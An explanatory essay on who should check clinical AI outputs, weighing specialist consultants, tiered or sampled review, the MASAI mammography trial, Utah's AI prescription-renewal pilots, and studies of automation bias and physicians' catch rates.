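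But pathologists know the diseases as well as the technique. They examine tissue, often from only a few organs, whereas Joan's four outputs were a note, an X-ray finding, a diagnosis and a risk score. A course in validating models would not teach someone to tell pneumonia from fluid on an X-ray, which the hospital's radiologists can already do. An AI specialist can determine how often a model is wrong and for which patients, but will often need another specialist to judge whether a particular output is wrong.

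Laboratory medicine, which Cosgriff and colleagues also cite, is a better match. Laboratory staff make sure their machine measures potassium accurately, and the physician on the ward decides whether a surprising result makes sense for the patient. Neither could easily do the other's job. Most of the proposals divide the work on AI roughly this way.

### The comparison with clinical pharmacy

Pharmacists do both parts of the consultant's job: they manage the formulary and advise on individual patients. Pharmacy also offers a model for the stewardship that Eaneff and colleagues proposed. The CDC, the US public health agency, tells hospitals to appoint a leader or co-leaders, such as a physician and a pharmacist, who are responsible for the results of antibiotic stewardship. It lists two ways to improve prescribing: preauthorization, which requires prescribers to get approval before using certain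 antibiotics, and prospective audit and feedback, in which the stewardship team reviews prescriptions and suggests changes.

Greene, Nesbitt and Nelson credit antimicrobial stewardship with better patient care, less inappropriate use of antimicrobials and less drug resistance. Pharmacy is the most useful precedent because it shows that a small team can improve decisions that other physicians continue to make. A hospital could copy stewardship's methods by requiring approval before anyone uses a high-risk model on a new group of patients, and by having specialists review a selection of outputs each week.

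Checking a diagnosis suggested by AI differs from checking a prescription because there are no fixed limits to check the diagnosis against. A pharmacist can compare a dose with the patient's weight, kidney function and other drugs, using limits that hold in any hospital. An AI model that works in one hospital may fail in another.

Pharmacists can also stop a drug from leaving the pharmacy. An AI output appears on the physician's screen within seconds, so a specialist can hold it back only if the hospital has designed the software to delay outputs for review. Preauthorization would therefore work better for access to a model than for each output.

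### Scarce specialists and Price's objection

A hospital has to find these specialists before it can rely on them. *The “Ecosystem as a Service (EaaS)” approach to advance clinical artificial intelligence* says that the need for data, experts and money has confined in-house development of clinical AI to major academic medical centres. According to The Regulatory Review, Price argues that many smaller or underfunded hospitals lack the support staff to test AI locally, so they rely on their clinicians instead.

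Hospitals could share specialists. *Algor-ethics*, a paper on critical care, describes how local clinical AI departments could join in a global virtual institution. Price wants academic centres, policymakers and nongovernmental organisations to develop standards that other hospitals can use. Sharing should work fairly well for reading the research on a model or questioning its vendor, because one team can do that once for all the hospitals.

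A shared team works less well for local testing. A test at the developers' own hospital would have missed the flaw Price describes in the pneumonia software. The team would need data from each hospital and someone there who understood how staff used the tool. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, based on interviews with 55 people working in healthcare in four European countries, found that arrangements are hard to transfer between hospitals because hospitals are organised so differently.

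Price has a further objection that would apply even if specialists were easier to find. He asks Michigan Law's readers to imagine a tool that does something that would otherwise require an ophthalmologist. If an ophthalmologist has to double-check its answers, he says, "you just lost the value of the tool." A clinic without an ophthalmologist would still need one.

This is a very good argument against requiring an expert to confirm every output. It is much weaker against the proposal by Marwaha and colleagues, whose consultant could approve the eye tool for a clinic and then monitor its results without seeing each patient. Price himself wants developers to test such tools with minimal clinician oversight. The experts he wants to audit random samples once the tools are in use would be doing specialist system review.

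The objection is still partly right. If regulators let only hospitals with an AI consultant use the eye tool, the clinics that need it most would probably get it last. But letting every clinic use it would leave some patients dependent on a tool that nobody nearby can evaluate. Shared audits would reduce that risk, provided someone pays for them and the clinics send in their results.

### If other physicians stop looking

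A physician who knows that a specialist has approved a tool may read its outputs less carefully. Suppose a hospital's AI produces 100 wrong outputs a month and physicians catch half of them, leaving 50. The hospital then hires a specialist, who withdraws the worst tools, cutting wrong outputs to 60. If physicians still catch half, only 30 get through. But if reassurance lowers that to a quarter, 45 get through, and most of the benefit is lost.

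These numbers are invented, and the true effect could be much smaller. It would also be hard to notice, because the consultant's own figures would show that the tools had improved.

Proponents reply that other physicians would still have a role. Marwaha and colleagues say that all clinicians still need AI literacy, the general knowledge needed to use AI outputs and judge their limits. McCoy and colleagues compare this with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). A physician doesn't need to know much about a scanner's physics, but must know when to order a scan, how to explain the result, and when it could mislead. McCoy and colleagues also hold clinicians responsible for the AI-assisted decisions they endorse.

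The MRI comparison is reasonable, but it describes what physicians ought to do. A busy physician may still treat the consultant's approval of a tool as approval of its latest output. A hospital can make that mistake less likely by stating what the approval covers. AMIA, the US association for medical informatics, distinguishes a governance loop, which sets standards and monitors performance, from a clinical loop, in which a professional judges whether an output should inform care. For Joan's draft note, the hospital could tell physicians that the consultant has measured how often the software gets drug lists wrong, but that nobody has checked the list in Joan's note.

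## The case for reviewing only some outputs

No hospital can check every line of every output as closely as Joan Pratt's drug list needed. Defenders of tiered review accept this limit and want reviewers to focus where checking is most likely to change what happens to a patient. They also accept that some errors in the lightly checked outputs will get through.

In *Balancing Innovation and Control*, a paper on European AI law, Bignami, Russo and colleagues (2025) argue that human oversight of every output is not always practical or necessary. They would base the amount of oversight on the harm an error could do, and clinicians would still check diagnoses, triage and treatment decisions.

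Hardian Health's *Clinician in the AI Loop* argues that if a manufacturer can count on a clinician to check its product's outputs, it can place the product in a lower-risk device class and has less reason to prove that the outputs are reliable on their own. Hardian would rather see manufacturers gather enough evidence for clinicians to rely on some outputs without checking them. This incentive is real, though Hardian has an interest in the answer because it consults for such manufacturers.

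### When review is worth its cost

Whether one output is worth reviewing depends on six quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the output is wrong.
- *c* is the catch rate.
- *H* is the harm that a catch prevents.
- *d* is the wrong override rate among correct outputs.
- *L* is the loss from a wrong override.
- *k* is the cost of the review, which is mostly the reviewer's time.

The output is wrong with probability p. The reviewer then catches the error with probability c and prevents harm H, so the average gain is p·c·H. The output is correct with probability 1 − p. The reviewer then spoils it with probability d, at a loss of L, so the average loss is (1 − p)·d·L. Review is worthwhile when the gain minus the loss exceeds the cost:

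p·c·H − (1 − p)·d·L > k

H, L and k must be in the same unit, such as money or a measure of health. An example with invented values is p = 0.02, H = 1,000, d = 0.01, L = 500 and k = 5.

| Catch rate | Gain from catches | Loss from wrong overrides | Gain minus loss | Worth a cost of 5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 4.9 | 5.1 | Yes, just |
| 0.4 | 8 | 4.9 | 3.1 | No |

Review is barely worthwhile here if the reviewer catches half the errors, and it is not worthwhile if the reviewer catches only two in five. Hospitals therefore need to know what share of errors reviewers actually catch, which trials can measure.

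The other quantities matter as much. Suppose the catch rate is 0.5 and the developers halve the error rate to 1%. The gain falls to 5 and the loss from wrong overrides rises to 4.95, so review achieves almost nothing even if it is free. Below that error rate, this reviewer would make care slightly worse. But if each error does ten times as much harm, review is worthwhile until the error rate falls to about 0.2%.

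The rule also shows a weakness in Bignami and colleagues' suggestion to tie oversight to potential harm alone. If H is 10,000 but the errors are so hard to see that a reviewer catches only 2% of them, the gain is 4 and the loss is 4.9. Requiring a signature on that output would be a mistake. The hospital should find a reviewer with better evidence, improve the tool, or stop using it.

Two things are easy to leave out of the calculation. An error in one output can spread to others, as the mistake in Joan's draft note did. The hospital also learns about the system from reviews, so it can have good reason to check some outputs even when the benefit to those patients alone wouldn't justify the check.

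### Choosing who handles a case

A hospital could also use a rule to decide, for each case, whether to accept the AI's answer or leave the diagnosis to a clinician. Nobody would check the answers the rule accepts. Dvijotham and colleagues built such a system in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (2023). Their method, *learned deferral*, uses past cases with a known AI score, clinicians' opinion and true diagnosis. It finds the scores at which the AI was more reliable and those at which the clinicians were.

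Suppose that for mammograms with middling scores, radiologists were right 90% of the time and the AI 75%. The system would then send new mammograms with those scores to radiologists. If the AI did slightly better than radiologists on mammograms with very low scores, the system would use the AI's answer for those. On data from a UK breast screening programme, the system produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual two readers while missing no more cancers, and it cut clinicians' workload by 66%. The test used old cases, so it couldn't show what would happen once radiologists worked alongside the system.

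*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason for dividing cases. In the experiment, professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their readings, but the AI predictions did not reliably do so.

The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own view, and they wrongly treated it as independent evidence. If a radiologist notices a faint shadow and the AI flags the same shadow, the flag adds less evidence than a separate test would, because both judgments come from the same image. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, a case should usually go to either the radiologist or the AI alone, and rarely to a radiologist assisted by AI.

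Both papers predate the full results of a large trial on real patients that used an AI score to divide work among radiologists.

### The MASAI trial

In standard screening in Sweden, two radiologists read each mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could identify the women who needed the second reader. According to Lund University's *AI support breast cancer screening fewer missed cancer cases*, the software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

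The investigators randomly assigned 105,934 women to an AI group or a control group and excluded 19 from the analysis. ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) recounts the earlier results. A 2023 analysis in *The Lancet Oncology* found that the AI group needed 44% fewer screen readings. If the control group had two readings per woman, the AI group had about 1.1, so roughly one woman in eight had a second reader. A later paper in *The Lancet Digital Health* reported 29% more cancers found at screening, 338 in the AI group against 262 in the control group.

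Screening could find more cancers and still miss dangerous ones. The main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which are breast cancers that screening did not find and physicians diagnosed before the next round or within two years. Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2026) published these results in *The Lancet* on January 31. HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group.

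ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* describes this as a 12% reduction. But the rates correspond to about 82 and 93 women, and chance alone could easily produce a gap of 11. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not worse than double reading by more than a set margin, and it succeeded.

The evidence that screening became more sensitive is stronger. Screening caught about 80.5% of the combined total of screen-detected and interval cancers in the AI group, compared with 73.8% in the control group. Epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, gives a p-value of 0.031 for the difference. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

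Some caution is still needed about the extra cancers. Screening found 76 more in the AI group, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Many of the rest may have been growing slowly enough to be found at the next screening round, and a few might never have caused harm. Longer follow-up would help distinguish the two groups.

MASAI is the best evidence so far that a risk score can safely direct radiologists' attention, at least with this software in Swedish screening. The trial doesn't show that hospitals can drop human review, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. It also both reduced the number of readers and gave the remaining ones AI marks, so the extra cancers found can't be attributed to the division of work alone.

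The result is some evidence against the advice to avoid AI-assisted radiologists, since the radiologists in the AI group did well with assistance. But no group in the trial had the AI handle low-risk mammograms alone, so the trial doesn't show whether that approach would have worked as well.

### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

Hardian describes software that goes further than MASAI did. Hardian's client Oxipit makes a tool that writes the reports for chest X-rays it classifies as normal and removes those X-rays from the radiologists' worklist. The tool is certified in Europe as class IIb, the second-highest risk class. People regularly audit a sample of its reports, but radiologists don't have to read every image.

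Normal images are a sensible place to try reviewing only some outputs. A radiologist who reads many of them in a row finds little to correct and could spend that time on abnormal images like Joan's, which this kind of tool should leave for a radiologist.

The dangerous error is for the software to report an abnormal image as normal. A tumour might then go unnoticed for a year, because nobody would have a reason to look again. The maker can lower this risk by having the software clear only images that it scores as very likely to be normal, though the software would then save less time. Hardian presents the tool as a good example but gives no trial results or count of missed findings. Its account therefore shows that autonomous reporting has passed certification, but provides little evidence of how safe it is in use.

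### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah plans to withdraw physician review in stages from a pilot in which Doctronic, a health technology company, uses AI to renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) explains that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah waived those requirements for the pilot, and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

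The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite the word "Draft" in the title, the parties signed it in October 2025. Its drug list includes furosemide, a diuretic commonly used for heart failure. If this was the drug Joan ran out of, and she lived in Utah, she could have asked Doctronic for a renewal that day.

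She would first verify her identity and photograph her pill bottle. The system would match the name and dose and check them against Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy records. It would then ask whether the drug was working, whether she had side effects, what else she took, and whether her health had changed. If she mentioned worsening breathlessness, it should pass her to a physician. Otherwise it could recommend another 30, 60 or 90 days of the same dose. It can't start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

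A prompt renewal might have kept Joan out of the emergency department. The review rule therefore has to account for how long review makes the patient wait, as well as how much of the physician's time it takes.

In October 2026 Utah began a second pilot, in which an app from Nolla Health prescribes acne creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) sets out its stages, which follow the same pattern:

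| Physician review | Doctronic, renewals | Nolla, acne treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Every prescription, before it goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Every prescription, afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| A monthly sample | 5–10% | At least 10% |

According to the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), Doctronic has to demonstrate consistent safety before it moves from one stage to the next. The agreement lists what to measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no score that Doctronic must reach. In October 2026, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that a physician still had to approve every renewal.

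### The first results from Utah

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* covers the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a physician asked for more information, a second physician reviewed the case. At least one physician found renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. At these rates, the AI would recommend renewal for 720 of every 1,000 requests. The first physician would ask for more information on about 65 of those, and neither physician would find renewal appropriate for about 22.

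The 97% agreement figure is biased upward because the second physician saw only the disputed cases, so a second opinion could raise agreement but never lower it. Agreement also doesn't measure how many of the AI's errors physicians catch, since a physician who approved everything would agree with the AI every time. Utah could measure this by mixing some recommendations known to be wrong in with the real ones and counting how many the physicians stopped.

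In the other 28% of cases, the AI did not recommend renewal. Physicians considered 31% of these decisions too cautious, and Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That would save physicians work but would probably also let some unsuitable renewals through, so physicians should check a large share of the additional approvals.

All these figures come from a small sample and from Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has begun an independent review. An early update in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and rated the disagreements from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside team that tried to misuse the system found possible vulnerabilities. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled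 most measurements of them for later stages.

The agreement and the licensing division's letter both require physicians to review every renewal in the second stage, shortly after it goes out, but Fierce Healthcare describes that stage as a check of 10% of cases.

### The dispute over renewals

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in April to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of the pilot only after it started. They argued that each refill requires a fresh judgement about the dose, side effects and the patient's other drugs, and that patients who keep refilling without that judgement may stay on the wrong treatment for years.

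The state refused the next day, saying that a physician was already reviewing every renewal. That was a fair answer about the pilot's first stage, but it gave the board no reason to accept the later stages, in which physicians would review renewals after the prescription was issued or not at all.

The board also describes renewal when it is done well. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the state's AI office points out that covering clinicians often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review. Most states, including Utah, let pharmacists give an emergency refill based on pharmacy records alone. Doctronic should be compared with these ordinary renewals as well as with a careful appointment, which some patients can't get. The office cites an estimate that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

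The office nevertheless concedes the board's main point about information. A pharmacy record shows that a patient collected a drug, but not the patient's recent kidney tests or blood pressure, or that a specialist advised stopping the drug last week. These facts matter most in long-term conditions, which are the ones the pilot covers. A physician who reviews only what the AI collected may miss them too.

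The office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain a patient's full medical record or arrange a video appointment first. It recommended that the company offer both but let patients decline, because a strict requirement could exclude the people with the worst access to care.

It also proposed extra checks for riskier drugs, which amounts to sorting the renewals into tiers:

- Doctronic would stop renewing flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms.
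- For the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel, it would ask about bleeding before every refill, and patients would see a physician after about 90 days.
- For the diuretic chlorthalidone, it would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at day 90.

These changes show how hard it is to set the tiers. Clinical experts had reviewed the list before launch and removed several drugs. The memorandum still describes the list as excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, yet it calls for blood tests for patients taking chlorthalidone. Furosemide was also on the original list, and physicians usually monitor potassium and kidney function in patients who take it. Utah has since dropped two drugs, according to HealthDay.

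Utah seems to have learned from the dispute. Nolla met the licensing board before its pilot began, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the state is adding outside evaluators. The state has also approved August AI to renew prescriptions and Expect Fitness to plan pelvic floor therapy. *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (Holland & Knight, 2026) reports that both start with clinicians reviewing the AI's work.

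### Errors that avoid review

Tiered review depends on a person or software estimating risk correctly. If the score that sorts the outputs is poorly calibrated, some risky ones will go unchecked. Suppose a hospital reviews only outputs with an estimated chance of error of at least 2%. If the outputs scored at 1% are really wrong 3% of the time, the hospital will skip worthwhile reviews. With the invented values and a catch rate of 0.5, each would have gained about 10 at a cost of 5. The hospital wouldn't learn this from its reviews, which cover only outputs with higher scores. It also couldn't rely on a score's good results elsewhere, as the uneven record of Epic's sepsis model showed.

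If a system sends only its uncertain outputs to a physician, it will also leave unreviewed any wrong answers it gives with high confidence. Joan's suggested diagnosis could easily have been one of these, because the note and the X-ray finding agreed. In MASAI, a radiologist still looked at every mammogram with a low score, which gave some protection against this kind of error.

If nobody routinely reviews the low-risk outputs, checking a random sample can still catch confident errors, but it finds rare ones slowly. Suppose 1 renewal in 1,000 is dangerously wrong and each patient has one renewal. The chance that Utah's first 250 patients would include no dangerous renewal is about 78%, and for the first 1,250 it is about 29%. After that, a 10% sample would contain, on average, one in ten of the dangerous renewals, and a 5% sample one in twenty. If the reviewer recognised half of those in the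 sample, they would find on average one in 20 of all dangerous renewals with the 10% sample, or one in 40 with the 5% sample.

Reviewing only a random sample of outputs may be acceptable for an acne cream that can cause dryness and peeling. It is much harder to defend for blood thinners or for chest X-rays, where the AI could miss a tumour. A hospital can improve on random sampling by reviewing more of the outputs where an error would do the most harm.

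A hospital can also look at what happened to patients afterwards, as MASAI did when it counted interval cancers. If software clears chest X-rays, the hospital could check which of those patients were diagnosed with lung cancer within the next two years and have a radiologist reread their images. This would find many missed tumours that reviewing a small sample of outputs would not, although too late to help those patients.

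### Whether anyone keeps checking

Sampling and follow-up protect patients only if a hospital continues them after launch. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved clinicians in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after the software went live.

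Yesil's conclusion that human oversight "vanishes" at launch goes further than the review's evidence supports. Researchers often write about building and introducing a tool, and may not mention a committee that checks its results each month. Twelve studies is also a small sample. But if hospitals were running careful audits, at least a few of these papers would probably have mentioned one, since it would have strengthened their case for the tool.

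This problem is more serious for tiered review than for the other arrangements because, when software clears outputs that nobody reads, a formal audit may be the only way to find out that a tool has started to fail. A physician who reads every output may notice the failure without an audit. A six-point checklist published by the same team as the review covers the stages from design to maintenance after launch.

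Utah's agreement includes much of what those studies did not report. Doctronic must send the state monthly figures on how often physicians agreed with its AI, and report any complaints or harm it learns of. The state can end the pilot at any time. A hospital that stops reviewing some outputs from its own tools would need a similar arrangement, with a named person who has the authority to restore full review.

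## Who catches AI errors, and what training adds

Whether review is worth its cost depends heavily on the catch rate. Arguments about who would have the best catch rate often mix up three claims:

- Training helps physicians use good advice.
- Training helps physicians reject bad advice.
- Specialists reject bad advice better than other physicians do.

Evidence for one of these isn't evidence for the others. A physician who learns to write better prompts will get more from a chatbot's correct answers, but may be just as likely to follow its errors. "Specialist" is also ambiguous. It can mean an expert in reading X-rays, such as a radiologist, or an expert in AI, such as an algorithmic consultant. The experiments on expertise have mostly tested people like the radiologist.

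To measure how often physicians catch AI errors, researchers have to know which outputs are wrong. Many therefore plant errors, or write false advice and tell physicians it came from an AI.

### Junior clinicians and invented content

*Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) reports a result, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in September 2026, that junior clinicians found only 15.8% of the hallucinations in medical information GPT-4o had generated for simulated encounters. Thirteen percent of the clinicians found none, and the group did no better when the clinical stakes were higher.

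Ashoo is a physician who writes a newsletter on medical AI, so this account is second-hand. It omits the number of clinicians and the kinds of hallucination they faced, and the 15.8% is provisional until someone checks it against the paper. GPT-4o is also an old model. Newer models probably make fewer errors, but the remaining errors may be harder to spot.

If the 15.8% catch rate is roughly right, it is low enough to affect whether to review at all. In the earlier example with invented values, review needed a catch rate of about 50% to be worth its cost. At 15.8%, catches would add 3.2 and wrong overrides would subtract 4.9, so review would make care slightly worse even if the reviewers worked for free.

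The finding about stakes is a problem for tiered review. If physicians don't naturally look harder at outputs that could kill someone, labeling those outputs high-risk may not be enough, and the hospital has to add safeguards to the riskier tiers, such as a second reader or more time for review.

An earlier test in China supports the same conclusion. Zhou and colleagues gave general practice trainees simulated GPT-4o answers to exam-style clinical questions and asked them to mark each answer as correct, incorrect or uncertain. The trainees struggled to identify the errors (described in Iyamu, Wheelans and colleagues, 2026, *AI and algorithmic literacy among health workers*). Including "uncertain" as an option was sensible, because a physician who is unsure can still look up the answer before acting on it.

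Misleading AI explanations may harm beginners more than correct ones help them. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 novice medical students to different kinds of AI explanation. Misleading explanations made the students' diagnoses less accurate, while correct ones did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation. Nobody proposes that novice students review AI outputs, but the result suggests that review could go badly when the reviewer knows little about the clinical question.

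### Radiologists and other physicians

The best comparison of experts with non-experts is an older study, *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021). The researchers asked 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine to diagnose eight chest X-rays, each with a short case history and a suggested diagnosis. The suggestion was wrong for two of the eight. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI.

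| Diagnoses in the two cases with wrong advice | Radiologists | Internal and emergency medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both | 28% | 17% |
| Right in one | 44% | 41% |
| Right in neither | 28% | 42% |
| Average share right | 50% | 38% |

Gaube and colleagues report the shares of physicians who were right in both cases or in neither, and the other figures can be calculated from these. The averages are close to catch rates, although a physician could recognise that the advice was wrong and still choose another wrong diagnosis.

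The radiologists caught more errors, but bad advice seems to have hurt them about as much as it hurt the other physicians. The radiologists did 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the others did 38% better. The radiologists' advantage therefore probably came from being better at reading X-rays rather than from being harder to mislead. Nobody read the X-rays without advice, so the experiment can't show how many of the mistakes the physicians would have made anyway.

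Radiologists also rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, but the label made no significant difference to their diagnoses. A course that teaches physicians to distrust AI may therefore change how they rate a tool more than how they use it.

The wrong advice reduced accuracy most in certain cases. Two of the X-rays had abnormalities in places where readers often miss them, behind the heart and at the tops of the lungs, and accuracy on both depended heavily on whether the advice was right. Radiology training can teach physicians to check those places every time, which might protect patients from wrong AI findings better than a lecture on how AI works.

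Each physician in the study saw only two wrong suggestions, and the participants completed it online with no patient at risk. Most were under 35. The study is good evidence that clinical expertise helps, but the exact catch rates could easily differ in a hospital.

### Experience with mammograms

Radiologists also differ among themselves. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists of varying experience read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks, and the radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

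The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly:

| Radiologists | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were correct, the three groups performed almost identically, so a hospital that tested its radiologists only on ordinary cases would have seen no reason to prefer the most experienced ones. The most experienced group outperformed the others only when the suggestions were wrong, and even then it got fewer than half of the cases right.

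The review warns against applying these percentages directly to practice because the AI was simulated. Its errors were also unusually frequent, and a hospital would probably stop using a mammography tool that was wrong 30% of the time. With a better tool, radiologists would encounter errors less often and could become less watchful, as AHRQ's description of automation complacency suggests, so the real catch rate might be even lower.

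### Later tests of experience

Both of those studies predate most of the AI that physicians now use, but later ones mostly agree that experience helps. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) compared students with qualified radiographers, the staff who take X-rays and sometimes interpret them. Wrong AI feedback cut the students' accuracy by 9.6% and the radiographers' by 4.3%.

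The strongest evidence that experience helps readers catch AI errors comes from brain scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without the AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19.

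The very experienced readers ignored the AI's false alarms completely. But there were only three of them, and they still wrongly saw something suspicious in 11 of the 30 readings, with or without the AI. The result also covers only false alarms, and readers may find it easier to dismiss a mark on the image than to find an abnormality the AI missed.

A newer mammography study suggests why findings that AI misses are so hard for radiologists to catch. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that nothing was there. Eye tracking showed that they looked at those cancers less often and for less time. A radiologist who knows how to recognise a tumour may therefore still miss it because the AI didn't flag it.

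This evidence gives hospitals a good reason to send image findings to readers experienced with that kind of image. It does not justify withholding AI from less experienced physicians. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026), a study of collapsed lungs, points out that junior readers gain the most from correct alerts and lose the most from wrong ones. The study's emergency medicine specialists also improved by 42.6 percentage points in subtle cases, so experienced physicians need help too.

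### Seeing the error and still following the AI

Catch rates can overstate how well review works, because a physician may recognise an error and still act on the AI's answer. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) tested this with residents, doctors still training in a specialty. They read breast images with AI risk estimates, chose a BI-RADS category, and then decided what should happen to the patient.

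When the AI was wrong and the residents chose the right category, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI 19.4% of the time. The opposite combination, a wrong category with the right management, occurred in only 4.3% of evaluations. The researchers think trainees judge independently when describing an image but defer to the AI when deciding on treatment.

Something similar could happen to the endocrinologist with the thyroid nodule, who was right about the cyst but had good legal reasons to order the biopsy. The residents were in a simulation, so fear of a lawsuit can't be the whole explanation. Suppose a hospital has 100 wrong outputs and its physicians recognise 50 of them. If they follow the AI in a fifth of those 50 anyway, only 40 patients benefit. A study that measured only recognition would overstate the benefit by a quarter.

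### When reviewers reject correct advice

Reviewers can also introduce errors by rejecting correct AI outputs, and few of the experiments on automation bias measure this properly. An exception is *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025), a study of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In 16% of cases, the examiners disregarded a correct AI suggestion and made the wrong diagnosis.

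According to the published counts, the examiners reached the right diagnosis 55 times when the AI was wrong, out of about 1,030 decisions. If 16% refers to all the decisions, they reached the wrong diagnosis about 165 times when the AI was right, or three wrong overrides for every AI error they caught. The AI was right in roughly 85% of decisions and the examiners in 74%, so the examiners would have been more accurate if they had accepted every suggestion.

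This doesn't settle whether to review such outputs, because some errors do more harm than others. Catching one missed cancer may be worth several unnecessary biopsies.

The study's experts were also significantly more likely than its non-experts to abandon a correct initial diagnosis despite a correct suggestion from the AI. Non-experts were more likely to use correct advice to fix a mistake. The confidence that helps experts reject wrong AI outputs could also lead them to reject correct ones. If the AI is right nearly all the time, a hospital might gain little from an expert who catches more errors but also overrides more correct outputs.

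### Twenty hours of AI training

The experiments so far concern expertise in the clinical task. Training in AI is a different remedy. The trial people cite most often against it is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, *NEJM AI*, April 2026). The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what large language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate the answers critically.

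Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use ordinary reference material and, if they wanted, recommendations from GPT-4o. The researchers inserted clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations for half the physicians and inserted none for the rest. Other physicians, who didn't know which group an answer came from, graded the diagnostic reasoning.

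The physicians who received only good recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received some bad ones scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in about 90% of cases, and the second group's in 76%.

Those averages cover all six cases, three of which had no inserted errors in either group. If the two groups did equally well on those three, first-choice accuracy in the other three fell from about 90% to about 62%. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the errors probably had a larger effect on those who saw them.

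The trial shows that physicians can finish a fairly substantial AI literacy course, including lessons on evaluating AI answers, and still do much worse when the advice is bad. A hospital therefore shouldn't treat a certificate from such a course as proof that its physicians can review outputs safely. Ashoo takes the trial to show that the training made no difference to automation bias, but it can't show that because every physician in it had taken the course. Untrained physicians might have lost 30 points to the same errors, or 14.

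The 14 points also don't measure automation bias alone, because no group worked without AI. The bad recommendations may have misled physicians, which would be automation bias, but those physicians also missed out on three good recommendations that the other group received.

An earlier trial suggests that the second effect could be large. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, researchers randomly assigned 60 AI-trained physicians in Pakistan to use either a language model and ordinary references or the references alone. The format was much the same, with 75 minutes for up to six cases. Physicians with the model scored 71.4% and those without it scored 42.6%. The adjusted difference was 27.5 percentage points.

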